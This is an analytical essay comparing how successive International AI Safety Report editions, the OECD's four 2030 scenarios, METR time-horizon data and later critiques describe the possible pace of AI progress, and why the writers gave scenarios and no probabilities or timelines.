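The scenarios come from an OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which sets them out at length. Section 1.3 of the safety report gives a shorter version. OECD working papers don't represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries.

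### One software project in four futures

Suppose a group of clinics wants a new online booking system that would take a skilled software engineer three working weeks, or 120 hours, to build. How much of this project could an AI system do in 2030?

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and lose track of what they are doing in longer work. In building a booking system for clinics, for example, an AI could write the page where patients choose an appointment, but an engineer would have to divide up the project, explain how the clinics work, check the results and fit the pieces together. Progress could stall if larger training runs bring diminishing returns, if compute or investment runs short, or if nobody finds a major new algorithm. The historical comparison is passenger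 aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

If progress slows, AI systems become useful assistants that remember relevant facts, correct some of their own errors and complete clearly defined tasks that take a person hours or days. The engineer could hand over whole components, such as the appointment reminders, but would still define each one and review the important decisions. Scaling and new algorithms still help, but less than before, and the reasoning methods that worked well in mathematics and coding don't carry over to other fields as well as developers hoped. Investors then see lower returns, which makes further scaling harder. The report compares this to antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s because researchers had already found the easy ones.

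In the scenario where progress continues, AI changes as remarkably from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. AI systems are like expert collaborators and can do many digital tasks that might take a person a month. An engineer could describe what a group of clinics needs and set some limits, and the AI would build the whole system, asking clinic staff questions along the way. This requires compute and data to keep growing without hitting a serious limit before 2030, and developers to overcome weaknesses such as current models being unable to keep learning after training. The comparison is with Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years over five decades.

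If progress accelerates, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, although AI-guided robots still mostly lag behind. The clinics might only need to ask the AI to reduce missed appointments, without specifying a booking system. The AI could then decide what to build, build it, and change the plan if patients ignored the result. This scenario combines continued scaling with major algorithmic breakthroughs and growing help from AI in developing AI. The comparison is DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020 as new methods replaced old ones.

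### How the OECD built the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues combined a literature review, expert interviews, standard foresight methods and extrapolations of past trends, using information on AI capabilities up to October 2025.

The paper names the nine technical experts the OECD team interviewed. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report, and Álvaro Soto, Fredrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings, Stuart Russell and Susan Leavy are among its senior advisers. The other two are Jonas Sandbrink, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which houses most of the report's secretariat, and Hiroshi Ishiguro. The OECD team also thanks the safety report's two lead writers for their input. The scenarios are not an independent check on the report's view of the future, because largely the same circle of people informed both. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures also reviewed the scenarios, but the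 paper doesn't give the number of reviewers.

The interviewers asked the experts what peak performance they expected AI to reach reliably by 2030, and when, if ever, it would exceed people at most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. The answers show the disagreement better than the earlier editions did. The experts generally expected faster progress on well-defined problems, such as mathematics and programming, than in robotics or in open-ended work that is hard to check. They disagreed about whether better reasoning on short problems would extend to long-term planning in complex, changing environments. Some thought more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) could make AI more creative, while others thought current designs fundamentally limit its creativity. The paper doesn't report who held each view or how many did.

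The OECD team described all four scenarios with its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales for abilities such as language, problem solving, creativity and physical manipulation. Level 5 on each scale is roughly human performance. The OECD rated the leading AI systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The team chose hypothetical scores for 2030 to illustrate each scenario, so they are not evidence that AI will reach those levels.

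The extrapolations rely on research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks and then tested how often AI models could complete them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI itself works. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

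Hobbs and colleagues started from a horizon of 137 minutes for software tasks and assumed a different doubling time in each scenario. The table shows the results, with scores on two of the nine indicators. AI systems scored 2 on both in late 2024.

| Scenario | Assumption about doublings | 50% time horizon in mid-2030 | Problem solving | Physical manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more, then none | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
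| Slows | Each takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 3 | 2 |
| Continues | Each takes seven months | 24 days | 4 | 3 |
| Accelerates | Each comes 10% faster than the last | Over 1 month | 5 | 4 |

In the "continues" scenario, for example, eight doublings take 56 months, about the time from late 2025 to mid-2030. They multiply 137 minutes by 256, giving about 585 hours. That is 24 days of 24 hours but more than 14 working weeks of 40 hours, so the paper's days are 24 hours long. Its "2 days" therefore means 48 hours of work, or a little over one working week.

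The clinics' 120-hour project is therefore 30 times longer than the AI could complete at a 50% success rate in the "stalls" scenario and two and a half times longer in the "slows" scenario, but well within reach if progress continues. The clinics would need a higher success rate than that. The paper puts GPT-5's horizon at an 80% success rate at only 26 minutes. Eight doublings would raise it to about 111 hours, so an AI on this trend would complete a 120-hour project nearly 80% of the time.

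That is probably too optimistic for a real project. METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by software, while a clinic's staff may want incompatible things or change their minds halfway through. Bengio and colleagues note that the test tasks leave out such complications, so results on them may overstate progress.

The projected date for the acceleration scenario depends heavily on how much faster each doubling is assumed to come than the last. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary, and they calculate that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a figure of 30%, but in 2034 with 3%. They treat the extrapolations as one input among many, and they base the scenarios more on their reading of the research and on the interviews.

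### What "plausible" has to mean

Both texts call all four scenarios plausible without defining the word. Hobbs and colleagues come closest to a definition when they conclude that there isn't enough evidence to discount any of the four. On that reading, a plausible scenario is one that can't yet be ruled out, so the word is as weak as "possible" in the earlier editions. "Plausible" can't mean "likely", because the scenarios exclude one another and at most one can have a probability above 50%.

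They set a low bar for calling a scenario plausible, since they include a complete stall even though their own arguments suggest it is unlikely. They think researchers will likely find some algorithmic innovations that improve AI by 2030, and that scaling and reasoning training will probably bring at least incremental gains, even if the returns disappoint. Their case against an acceleration is that AI may not learn efficiently enough from limited data, and that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back research even if AI writes all the code. They don't estimate how likely these obstacles are to matter.

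Neither text ranks the scenarios by likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities, citing the uncertainty, and Bengio and colleagues report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". The four scenarios also don't cover every possible future, so their probabilities would add up to less than 100%. For example, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which doesn't fit neatly into any of them.

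However, the experts interviewed for the OECD paper described levels of AI performance in 2030 that matched the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some also found a stall or an acceleration plausible. The paper therefore separates what experts expect from what they only consider possible. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the safety report blurred this distinction, and the 2026 edition's summary of the scenarios leaves it out, presenting the four side by side. Nine interviews are too few to establish what the field expects, but a policymaker would probably want to know that these experts' expectations fell in the middle of the range.

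Other parts of the 2026 report point towards continued improvement. The introduction says that "most experts expect that AI will continue to improve", without citing a source. The executive summary describes current trends as "consistent with continued improvement", and section 1.3 goes slightly further, saying that key trends suggest capabilities will keep improving. None of this contradicts the four scenarios, since AI improves in three of them. But the sentence in the introduction does imply a partial ranking, because if most experts expect improvement, most do not expect a stall.

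These sentences don't help anyone choose between the "slows", "continues" and "accelerates" scenarios, because AI that "continues to improve" might be doing so at a quarter of its recent pace. A hurried reader could easily take them as support for "progress continues", but in that scenario AI keeps improving at its recent rapid pace. Depending on the scenario, the clinics would either buy a tool for their engineer or no longer need an engineer.

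"Consistent with" is also a weak phrase, because data from the start of a slowdown can look the same as data from a trend that will continue for years.

### An argument that the slowdown had already begun

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made almost the same point about METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, less than a week after the OECD paper came out. METR saw exponential growth, but they fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off.

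They used METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, which means that the horizon itself multiplies by the same factor each year. Ge and colleagues instead used the formula

horizon = ceiling × σ(a × release date + b),

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and a computer finds the ceiling, a and b that fit best. The important result is the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down. Their best fit put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

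A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Leading models had horizons of roughly two hours in mid-2025, so the fitted curve would level off at around four hours, close to the OECD's figure for a stall.

The S-curve fitted the 15 points much better than METR's exponential did, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison is unfair to METR, as the authors acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR minimised the error in the logarithm. An error of 30 minutes is small for a three-hour horizon but enormous for a one-minute horizon, and using the logarithm accounts for this. Without it, the few models with long horizons largely determine the shape of the curve, and nearly all of those came out within a year of each other.

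Ge and colleagues also offered a reason to expect a plateau. They modelled AI capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers add to it, each following its own S-curve. In their model, base capabilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, but reasoning models kept overall growth looking exponential. Reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026, after which only another breakthrough of similar size could sustain the pace. This mathematical argument is close to the sceptics' view of scaling in the earlier editions.

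The authors acknowledged that they had too little data to test the curves on models they hadn't used for fitting, and they wrote that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Their stated goal was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same goal.

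METR doesn't seem to have replied to the paper by name, but it discusses S-curves in general in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its latest measurements. METR considers an S-curve a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different estimated ceilings.

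If the data can't locate a ceiling, as the second part of this reply holds, they also can't show that a ceiling is far away. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that four growth patterns, one of which levels off, fitted the existing measurements equally well but produced different forecasts.

New models soon settled the narrower question of whether horizons would level off at around four hours. METR had published a horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the model is not among the 15 that Ge and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for this estimate, which is very wide but lies entirely above four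 hours.

The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 stays above the plateau under different methods of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the estimate changes under other reasonable choices. Leaving out publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, had one of the largest effects and reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. That is still well above both the S-curve's ceiling and the OECD's figure for a stall in 2030. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD paper describes.

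In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the S-curve paper first in a list of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but objects to assuming that it ends at the moment somebody analyses it.

The shape of the curve since then is harder to determine. None of METR's tasks was longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem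 for the OECD's extrapolations, which treat all doublings as equivalent. The trend has been more robust than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially five months after the date when Ge and colleagues expected gains from reasoning to start slowing. That counts against their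 two-part model but doesn't refute it, because they allowed for new breakthroughs, which companies may have made.

The same update gives some support to a different argument for a slowdown, that gains in mathematics and coding won't carry over to work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weak generalisation of this kind is one of the main reasons progress falls behind its recent pace in the OECD's "slows" scenario.

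## How the described range changed between 2024 and 2026

By February 2026, the slow end of the range included a complete halt, the fast end had a new stated cause, and the range had an end date. The table compares the three main editions on these points, on who or what the claim is based on, and on any hint of what the writers expected.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
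| Slow end | "Slowly" | "Slow" | Progress slows, plateaus or stalls |
| Fast end | "Extremely rapidly" | "Extremely rapid" | Progress accelerates dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research |
| Time horizon | "Near future" and "coming years" | "Coming months and years" | Up to 2030 |
| Attribution | Experts | Experts, the available evidence and the writers themselves | The writers' own judgement of what is plausible |
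| Central expectation | Further advances likely (section 2.4) | Further advances likely (section 1.3) | Trends fit continued improvement (executive summary) |

The full texts of the three editions show less change than their executive summaries do, because some of what looks new in the 2026 summary was already in the body of the earlier editions. Someone who read only the summaries would probably conclude that the range had widened and that the writers had become a little more confident that AI would keep improving.

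### The slow end

In the first two editions, the lowest pace is "slow". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the executive summary that progress could "slow or plateau", and in section 1.3 they made a stall the first of four scenarios.

This widened the range only if "slow" had previously excluded a stall. Neither earlier edition set a minimum pace, and in 2024 an expert who expected a stall would have had to choose "slow". Ana, the invented expert who gave slow progress an 80% chance, could now give 15% to a stall and 65% to slower progress without having changed her mind.

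New evidence about resources doesn't explain the change either, since it pointed in the opposite direction. In May 2024, the writers described an open debate about how long developers could keep scaling. By 2026, they considered exponential growth in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency technically feasible until around 2030. In a technical supplement to section 1.3, they concluded that energy shortages will probably not stop compute growth before the end of the decade.

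Yet the executive summary gives "bottlenecks in data or energy" as its example of why progress might slow or plateau. The two statements are compatible, because an unlikely bottleneck can still occur. But a better reason for doubt, given in the supplement, is that nobody knows whether companies will keep investing at the current rate. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute, and Bengio and colleagues cite projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If AI products don't earn enough to justify this spending, companies may cut back even if there is plenty of electricity. A policymaker who relied on the summary might watch power grids for early signs of a stall and give too little attention to AI companies' revenues.

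### The fast end

The 2026 executive summary says that progress could accelerate dramatically "if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself". This would be a feedback loop in which AI helps researchers write code and run experiments, so they build better AI sooner, and the better AI helps them even more. The summary warns that if each advance makes the next one easier, decades of progress could happen in years.

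Bengio's interim report had already noted, in the last paragraph of section 2.4, that developers might use general-purpose AI to automate and accelerate AI research. The January 2025 edition moved this idea up to the key information at the start of section 1.3, but its executive summary named inference-time scaling as what might "further accelerate capabilities". A year later, automated AI research replaced inference-time scaling as the possible cause of progress at the fast end of the range.

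The feedback loop gained prominence faster than the evidence for it grew. The 2026 edition still described the evidence on automating AI research as mixed, and it repeated the finding that AI agents beat people on two-hour research tasks but not on eight-hour ones. It also named obstacles that could weaken the loop. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it can take a long time to find out whether a new algorithm helps. Writing the code faster doesn't shorten that wait. The 2026 edition did add numerical estimates from a pilot study, in which two groups of forecasters gave median probabilities of 20% and 8% to a roughly threefold speed-up.

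### The time horizon

The change from "coming months and years" to 2030 makes the range easier to use because the period now has a definite end. It also makes the editions harder to compare. Most technologies can change more in four or five years than in six months, so a range that runs to 2030 should be wider than one for the coming months, even if no expert has changed their mind.

Bengio's 2025 report mentioned 2030 only in estimates of how long developers could keep increasing their resources. The 2026 report also used 2030 as the end point for capabilities, and it describes the path after that year only as even harder to forecast.

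### Experts, evidence and expectations

The 2024 report presented the range mainly as what experts thought possible. The January 2025 report began to state it in its own voice in the key findings, and the 2026 executive summary simply says that the different paths are plausible.

The 2026 edition no longer attributes each end of the range to experts, but it still cites a lack of expert consensus on which path is most likely. Some version of "experts disagree" appears at least seven times in section 1.3, and the disagreements are more specific than before. They include whether reasoning skills will generalise beyond mathematics and programming, how long algorithms can keep becoming more efficient, how much AI will speed up AI research, and how quickly businesses will adopt what developers build.

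The expectation of continued improvement appeared in the body of earlier reports before it reached the executive summary. Section 2.4 of the interim report says that scaling and better algorithms were "likely to add up and lead to further advancements", although there was no agreed method for predicting the pace. A heading in section 1.3 of the 2025 report states that existing training approaches "will likely extend model capabilities". In 2026 a similar judgement moved into the executive summary, where far more people would see it, but none of the three statements gives a speed.

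The 2026 edition is more informative about pace in an update at the end of section 1.3, where it says that developments since January 2025 had been largely consistent with the "rapid AI progress trajectories" in the previous edition. This judgement covers only one past year, but it applies the old labels to actual developments and leaves little doubt that the report did not consider 2025 a slow year.

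### Bengio's note on o3

Two publications between the main editions went beyond the range. The first was Bengio's note on OpenAI's o3 in the January 2025 report. The o3 test results had arrived too late for the main text.

Bengio called the results evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". He reasoned that inference-time scaling might overcome limitations that larger training runs had not. It makes a model more expensive to use, but he pointed to R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January, as a sign that researchers were bringing the cost down. He also wrote in the note that researchers needed to understand how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of AI development, an issue that the writers later linked to the fast end of the range.

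The key finding on future progress was unchanged, except for a footnote referring readers to the note. The edition therefore gave a range from slow to extremely rapid progress, alongside a note that discussed only the upper part of that range. The two are consistent, because one very good model is some evidence for faster progress but can't rule out a later slowdown. The note was also one person's assessment, written within weeks of the results, in a report whose disclaimer says it does not represent the views of the Chair.

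### The first Key Update

More evidence was available by October 2025, when the first Key Update appeared. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl for the online publication Transformer, summarised this evidence on the day the update was released. Since the start of the year, the leading score had risen from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-written questions from over 100 fields.

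These gains had come largely without bigger training runs. The three authors inferred that there were other clever techniques developers had not yet discovered, and that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". None of the main editions compares the likelihood of two possible paths so directly.

The inference is reasonable but not very strong. One successful technique shows that there was something left to find in 2024, but not how much is left now. The largest gains were also on problems with easily checked answers. On realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, AI systems still succeeded less than 40% of the time. The phrase "more likely to continue improving" again doesn't specify a speed. The article ends with a slightly bolder claim, that a wide range of futures is possible but that in many of them capabilities will continue to advance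 rapidly.

Four months later, the same three people led an edition that calls a plateau plausible and doesn't rank it against the alternatives. They may not have changed their minds, since an outcome can be plausible and still be less likely than its alternative. They had much the same evidence both times, but in Transformer they were giving their own opinion, while in the report they were summarising a research literature and had comments to consider from government nominees, companies and civil society groups.

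### Did opinion change, or only its description?

Much of the difference between the editions has explanations other than a change in expert opinion, including a change of writers. Daniel Privitera was lead writer of the first two editions, and Clare and Prunkl took over for the third. Only 13 of the 33 writers listed in the 2026 edition had belonged to the writing group a year earlier.

The method changed too. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explained that the team had drawn on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs expert forecasting studies, to present "more specific scenarios and forecasts" and help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. He did not say that experts had come to see a stall or an acceleration as more likely. The 2026 edition included a stall because it was one of the four OECD scenarios the team had decided to use.

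Showing that expert opinion had changed would require asking comparable groups of experts the same question at different times, and the passages on pace don't rest on such a comparison. According to the interim report, some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely". The passages don't make clear whether those experts changed their minds after o3 or still hold their 2024 view, which no longer has its own sentence.

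Expert opinion may well have shifted anyway. Reasoning models went from a new development to a standard product in about a year. Bengio admitted in the note on o3 that he had underestimated how soon AI would pass a test of abstract reasoning, but that shows a change in only one person's view, about one test. The editions are good evidence of what their writers chose to tell governments, but much weaker evidence of how the field's views changed.

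### The UN panel's single path

In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which Bengio co-chairs, described the future differently. At least four of its other 39 members had contributed to the safety reports, including Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser to all three main editions.

The panel's preliminary report states that the improvement of AI capabilities "has not slowed down and is potentially accelerating". It illustrates this with two measures:

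- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines roughly 40 benchmarks into one scale, rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

The panel could have dropped the word "potentially" for some measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four metrics by fitting different curves to past results and checking how well each curve predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

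The panel set out a single sequence of future stages, whereas the safety report gives four alternatives. In the short term, the panel describes larger models, widespread reasoning models and early AI agents that handle real-world tasks. In the medium term, AI can reason about causes, and networks of agents work together. In the long term, agents improve themselves and the technology accelerates exponentially. The panel says that shortages of energy and high-quality data hamper steady progress, but it does not include a scenario in which progress stops.

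The panel did not rule out a stall, though a government that read both documents could easily think that scientists had done so between February and July. The panel called the stages "possible" and gave no dates for them, so the sequence would still be correct if AI made no progress for ten years between the medium and long term. It therefore committed itself more than the safety report had on the direction of progress, and rather less on the speed.

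It is also unclear how many of the 40 members expect this sequence. They affirmed a broad consensus on the report as a whole, and the disclaimer says that no member has to endorse every point. The panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement, but its section on trajectories describes no disagreement about pace.

The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* presents a different claim as the central warning, namely that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This claim is about relative speed, so it could be true even if AI progress slowed, as long as safeguards improved even more slowly.

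### Faster pretraining in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which are more direct evidence about the fast end of the range. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Scaling laws describe this loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that tracking it is key to understanding how AI advances.

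OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the results, one for each side of a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

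This is surprising because, in the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one. If compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else changes, the curve should gradually flatten, but OpenAI's became much steeper. Something must have changed, such as how fast compute grew or the quality of the algorithms and data.

The steeper line covers only about nine months at one company, and there is a fairly mundane possible explanation for it. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless there is a better one.

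The two readings have different implications for the fast end of the range. If OpenAI was catching up, the rapid fall should end when the company has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute. The 2026 report's acceleration scenario requires fast progress to continue, with new breakthroughs and growing help from AI. The next year of data and data from other companies should help distinguish between the two readings. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) already gives the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer.

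Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability, because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A government that had tracked only pretraining loss would have missed the advance that led Bengio to write the note in January 2025.

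In 2026 the mismatch seems to have reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, describes a METR research note of 5 December about why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while broad capability measures, including the Epoch index, did not. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from writing more text as they work on a problem. If so, a model can be much better at predicting text without yet being much better at the tasks in the index.

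The loss figures also can't show whether AI is helping to speed up AI research, the feedback loop behind the 2026 report's acceleration scenario. The curve would look the same whether people or AI systems had found the improvements. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, which would be an instance of that loop.

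## Why the authors gave scenarios and no timeline

None of the three main editions gives a probability for any overall pace of progress or a date by which the writers expect AI to reach a particular level. The writers state some of their reasons, and readers can infer others.

### Scenario, forecast and timeline

A scenario describes one way the future could go, without any claim about how likely it is. In the OECD's "progress slows" scenario, for example, the AI systems of 2030 are useful assistants that still can't reliably learn new skills.

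A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or which outcome someone expects. The International AI Safety Report cites a forecast from a study in which experts gave AI models a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath.

A timeline is a forecast of a date. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task.

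Forecasts and timelines can turn out to be wrong. A scenario without a probability can't, although it can turn out to be irrelevant.

Some sentences in the reports look like timelines but are conditional projections, which describe what would happen if a trend continued without predicting that it will. In 2024, Bengio's team calculated that, if recent trends continued, developers would be training some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest published models of 2023. The 2026 edition projects that, if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, AI systems will be able to complete well-defined software tasks by 2030 that take an engineer several days. The second projection assumes a pace of improvement, so readers can't use it to predict that pace, and a journalist who leaves out the "if" turns it into a timeline that the report didn't give.

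The writers were willing to include numbers and dates from other people's forecasts about narrower subjects, including the odds of a sharp speed-up, but they gave no odds of their own for the overall pace.

### The reasons the writers gave

The first stated reason, given directly in Section 2.4 of the interim report, is that there is no agreed method for forecasting the pace of AI progress. The later editions explain some of the difficulty. Conceptual breakthroughs are so rare that researchers have little data on them, and Bengio's 2025 report concludes that researchers can't easily predict the next one by extrapolating past trends. The same report notes that progress on widely used tests had often surpassed experts' expectations, which is a reason to be wary of experts' forecasts, or at least to suspect that they are too low.

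Sarma and colleagues also consider AI forecasting immature. Few forecasts have known outcomes yet, so nobody can tell which forecasters are reliable. The field also lacks benchmarks that stay difficult for long, and it lacks independent checks on the most influential forecasting models. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, with researchers directing and checking it, but the point about known outcomes is easy to confirm, because nobody can fully score a forecast for 2047 today. The median of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey from the year before. A government that had based a long-term plan on the older figure would have had to reconsider the plan a year later.

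The lack of an agreed method is a good reason not to publish a single official number, but a weaker reason to leave out individual estimates. Bengio could have asked each of the 75 contributors to the interim report to assign probabilities to slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, and published all the answers. The answers wouldn't have represented the whole field, but they would have shown governments how much their own advisers disagreed.

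The second stated reason is a lack of consensus. The first two editions say in their introductions that a scientific consensus on AI's risks "is still being forged", so in many cases they do not put forward confident views. This concerns risks rather than pace, and two researchers can agree that AI will improve very quickly but disagree about whether this is dangerous. The clearest statement on pace is in the 2026 edition, which describes how little experts agree on which path is most likely.

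In a closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that the field was far from consensus on many important questions, and that discussing AI's capabilities and risks in a balanced way had been "especially important to me". A single probability for fast progress would have been hard to reconcile with that aim, since any number would have favoured one group of experts. Giving several probabilities would have avoided this problem.

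For their third reason, Bengio and colleagues argue that policymakers have to avoid both underestimating capabilities that emerge quickly and overreacting to technical advances that may have little practical use. They conclude that planning for several scenarios is "essential". When the edition came out, Bengio similarly told governments and businesses that a wise strategy is to prepare for all the plausible scenarios.

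Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare preparing for AI progress to defence planning. Even if military planners disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan, they plan for one because it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to respond to without preparation. The researchers recommend using AI forecasts in the same way, to decide which scenarios to prepare for rather than as precise predictions.

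Preparing for every plausible scenario works well when preparation mostly means writing plans. But a government also has to decide how much to spend on each scenario. A defence ministry, for example, can't sensibly divide its budget between ships, missiles and cyber defence without some idea of which threats are more likely.

The writers also leave it to policymakers to decide how cautious to be about uncertain risks. This explains why the reports recommend no policies, but not why they lack forecasts. As Sarma and colleagues point out, two officials can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, because one may care more about security and the other about innovation. Giving them both a probability would still let them decide for themselves.

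### Reasons a reader might infer

Diplomacy is an obvious possible reason for leaving out a timeline. Some 30 governments nominated reviewers for the drafts, and a vague range is easier for all of them to accept than a number. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) warn that involving policymakers in drafting can dilute scientific findings, especially when authors assign likelihoods to future scenarios.

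For this series, however, diplomacy is a weak explanation for the lack of a timeline, because governments cannot veto the text. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the final version, which came out anyway. The writers may still have avoided numbers because they expected objections, but the published text would not show this.

A more convincing reason is that the pace of AI progress depends partly on what governments do. The first two editions leave out the effects of regulation, but a full forecast would have to include them. Anyone who gives fast progress a 30% chance is also judging how likely governments are to restrict AI, and computer scientists have no special expertise in predicting that.

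The report's readers also make some of the decisions that affect the pace of AI progress. If governments read that very fast progress was 80% likely and restricted large training runs in response, progress might slow, and the forecast would look wrong because they had taken it seriously. In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team worried that uncertainty about AI's future can "evoke fatalism" and stressed that people's choices will determine that future. A published date for human-level AI could easily make readers more fatalistic.

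The writers may also have wanted to protect the rest of the report. If they had decided in May 2024 that a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, they would have looked wrong within eight months, when OpenAI released its o3 results, and some readers might then have trusted the chapters on cyberattacks and jobs less. Giving a wide range avoids this risk, though critics can call it evasive.

### How climate scientists handle the same problem

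The IPCC, on which the UK partly modelled the report's procedures, uses probabilities for some questions and avoids them for others. It describes the likelihood of many of its findings in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

IPCC reports give probabilities even though governments approve their summaries line by line, so government involvement can't by itself explain why the AI report gives none for the pace of progress. Governments may still affect which probabilities are published. According to Pouget and colleagues, critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic in order to reach political compromises.

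The IPCC has generally not given probabilities for future emissions. In 2000 it published 40 scenarios of how the world's population, economy and energy use might develop until 2100, without calling any of them more likely than the others. A year later it used these scenarios to project warming of between 1.4 and 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100.

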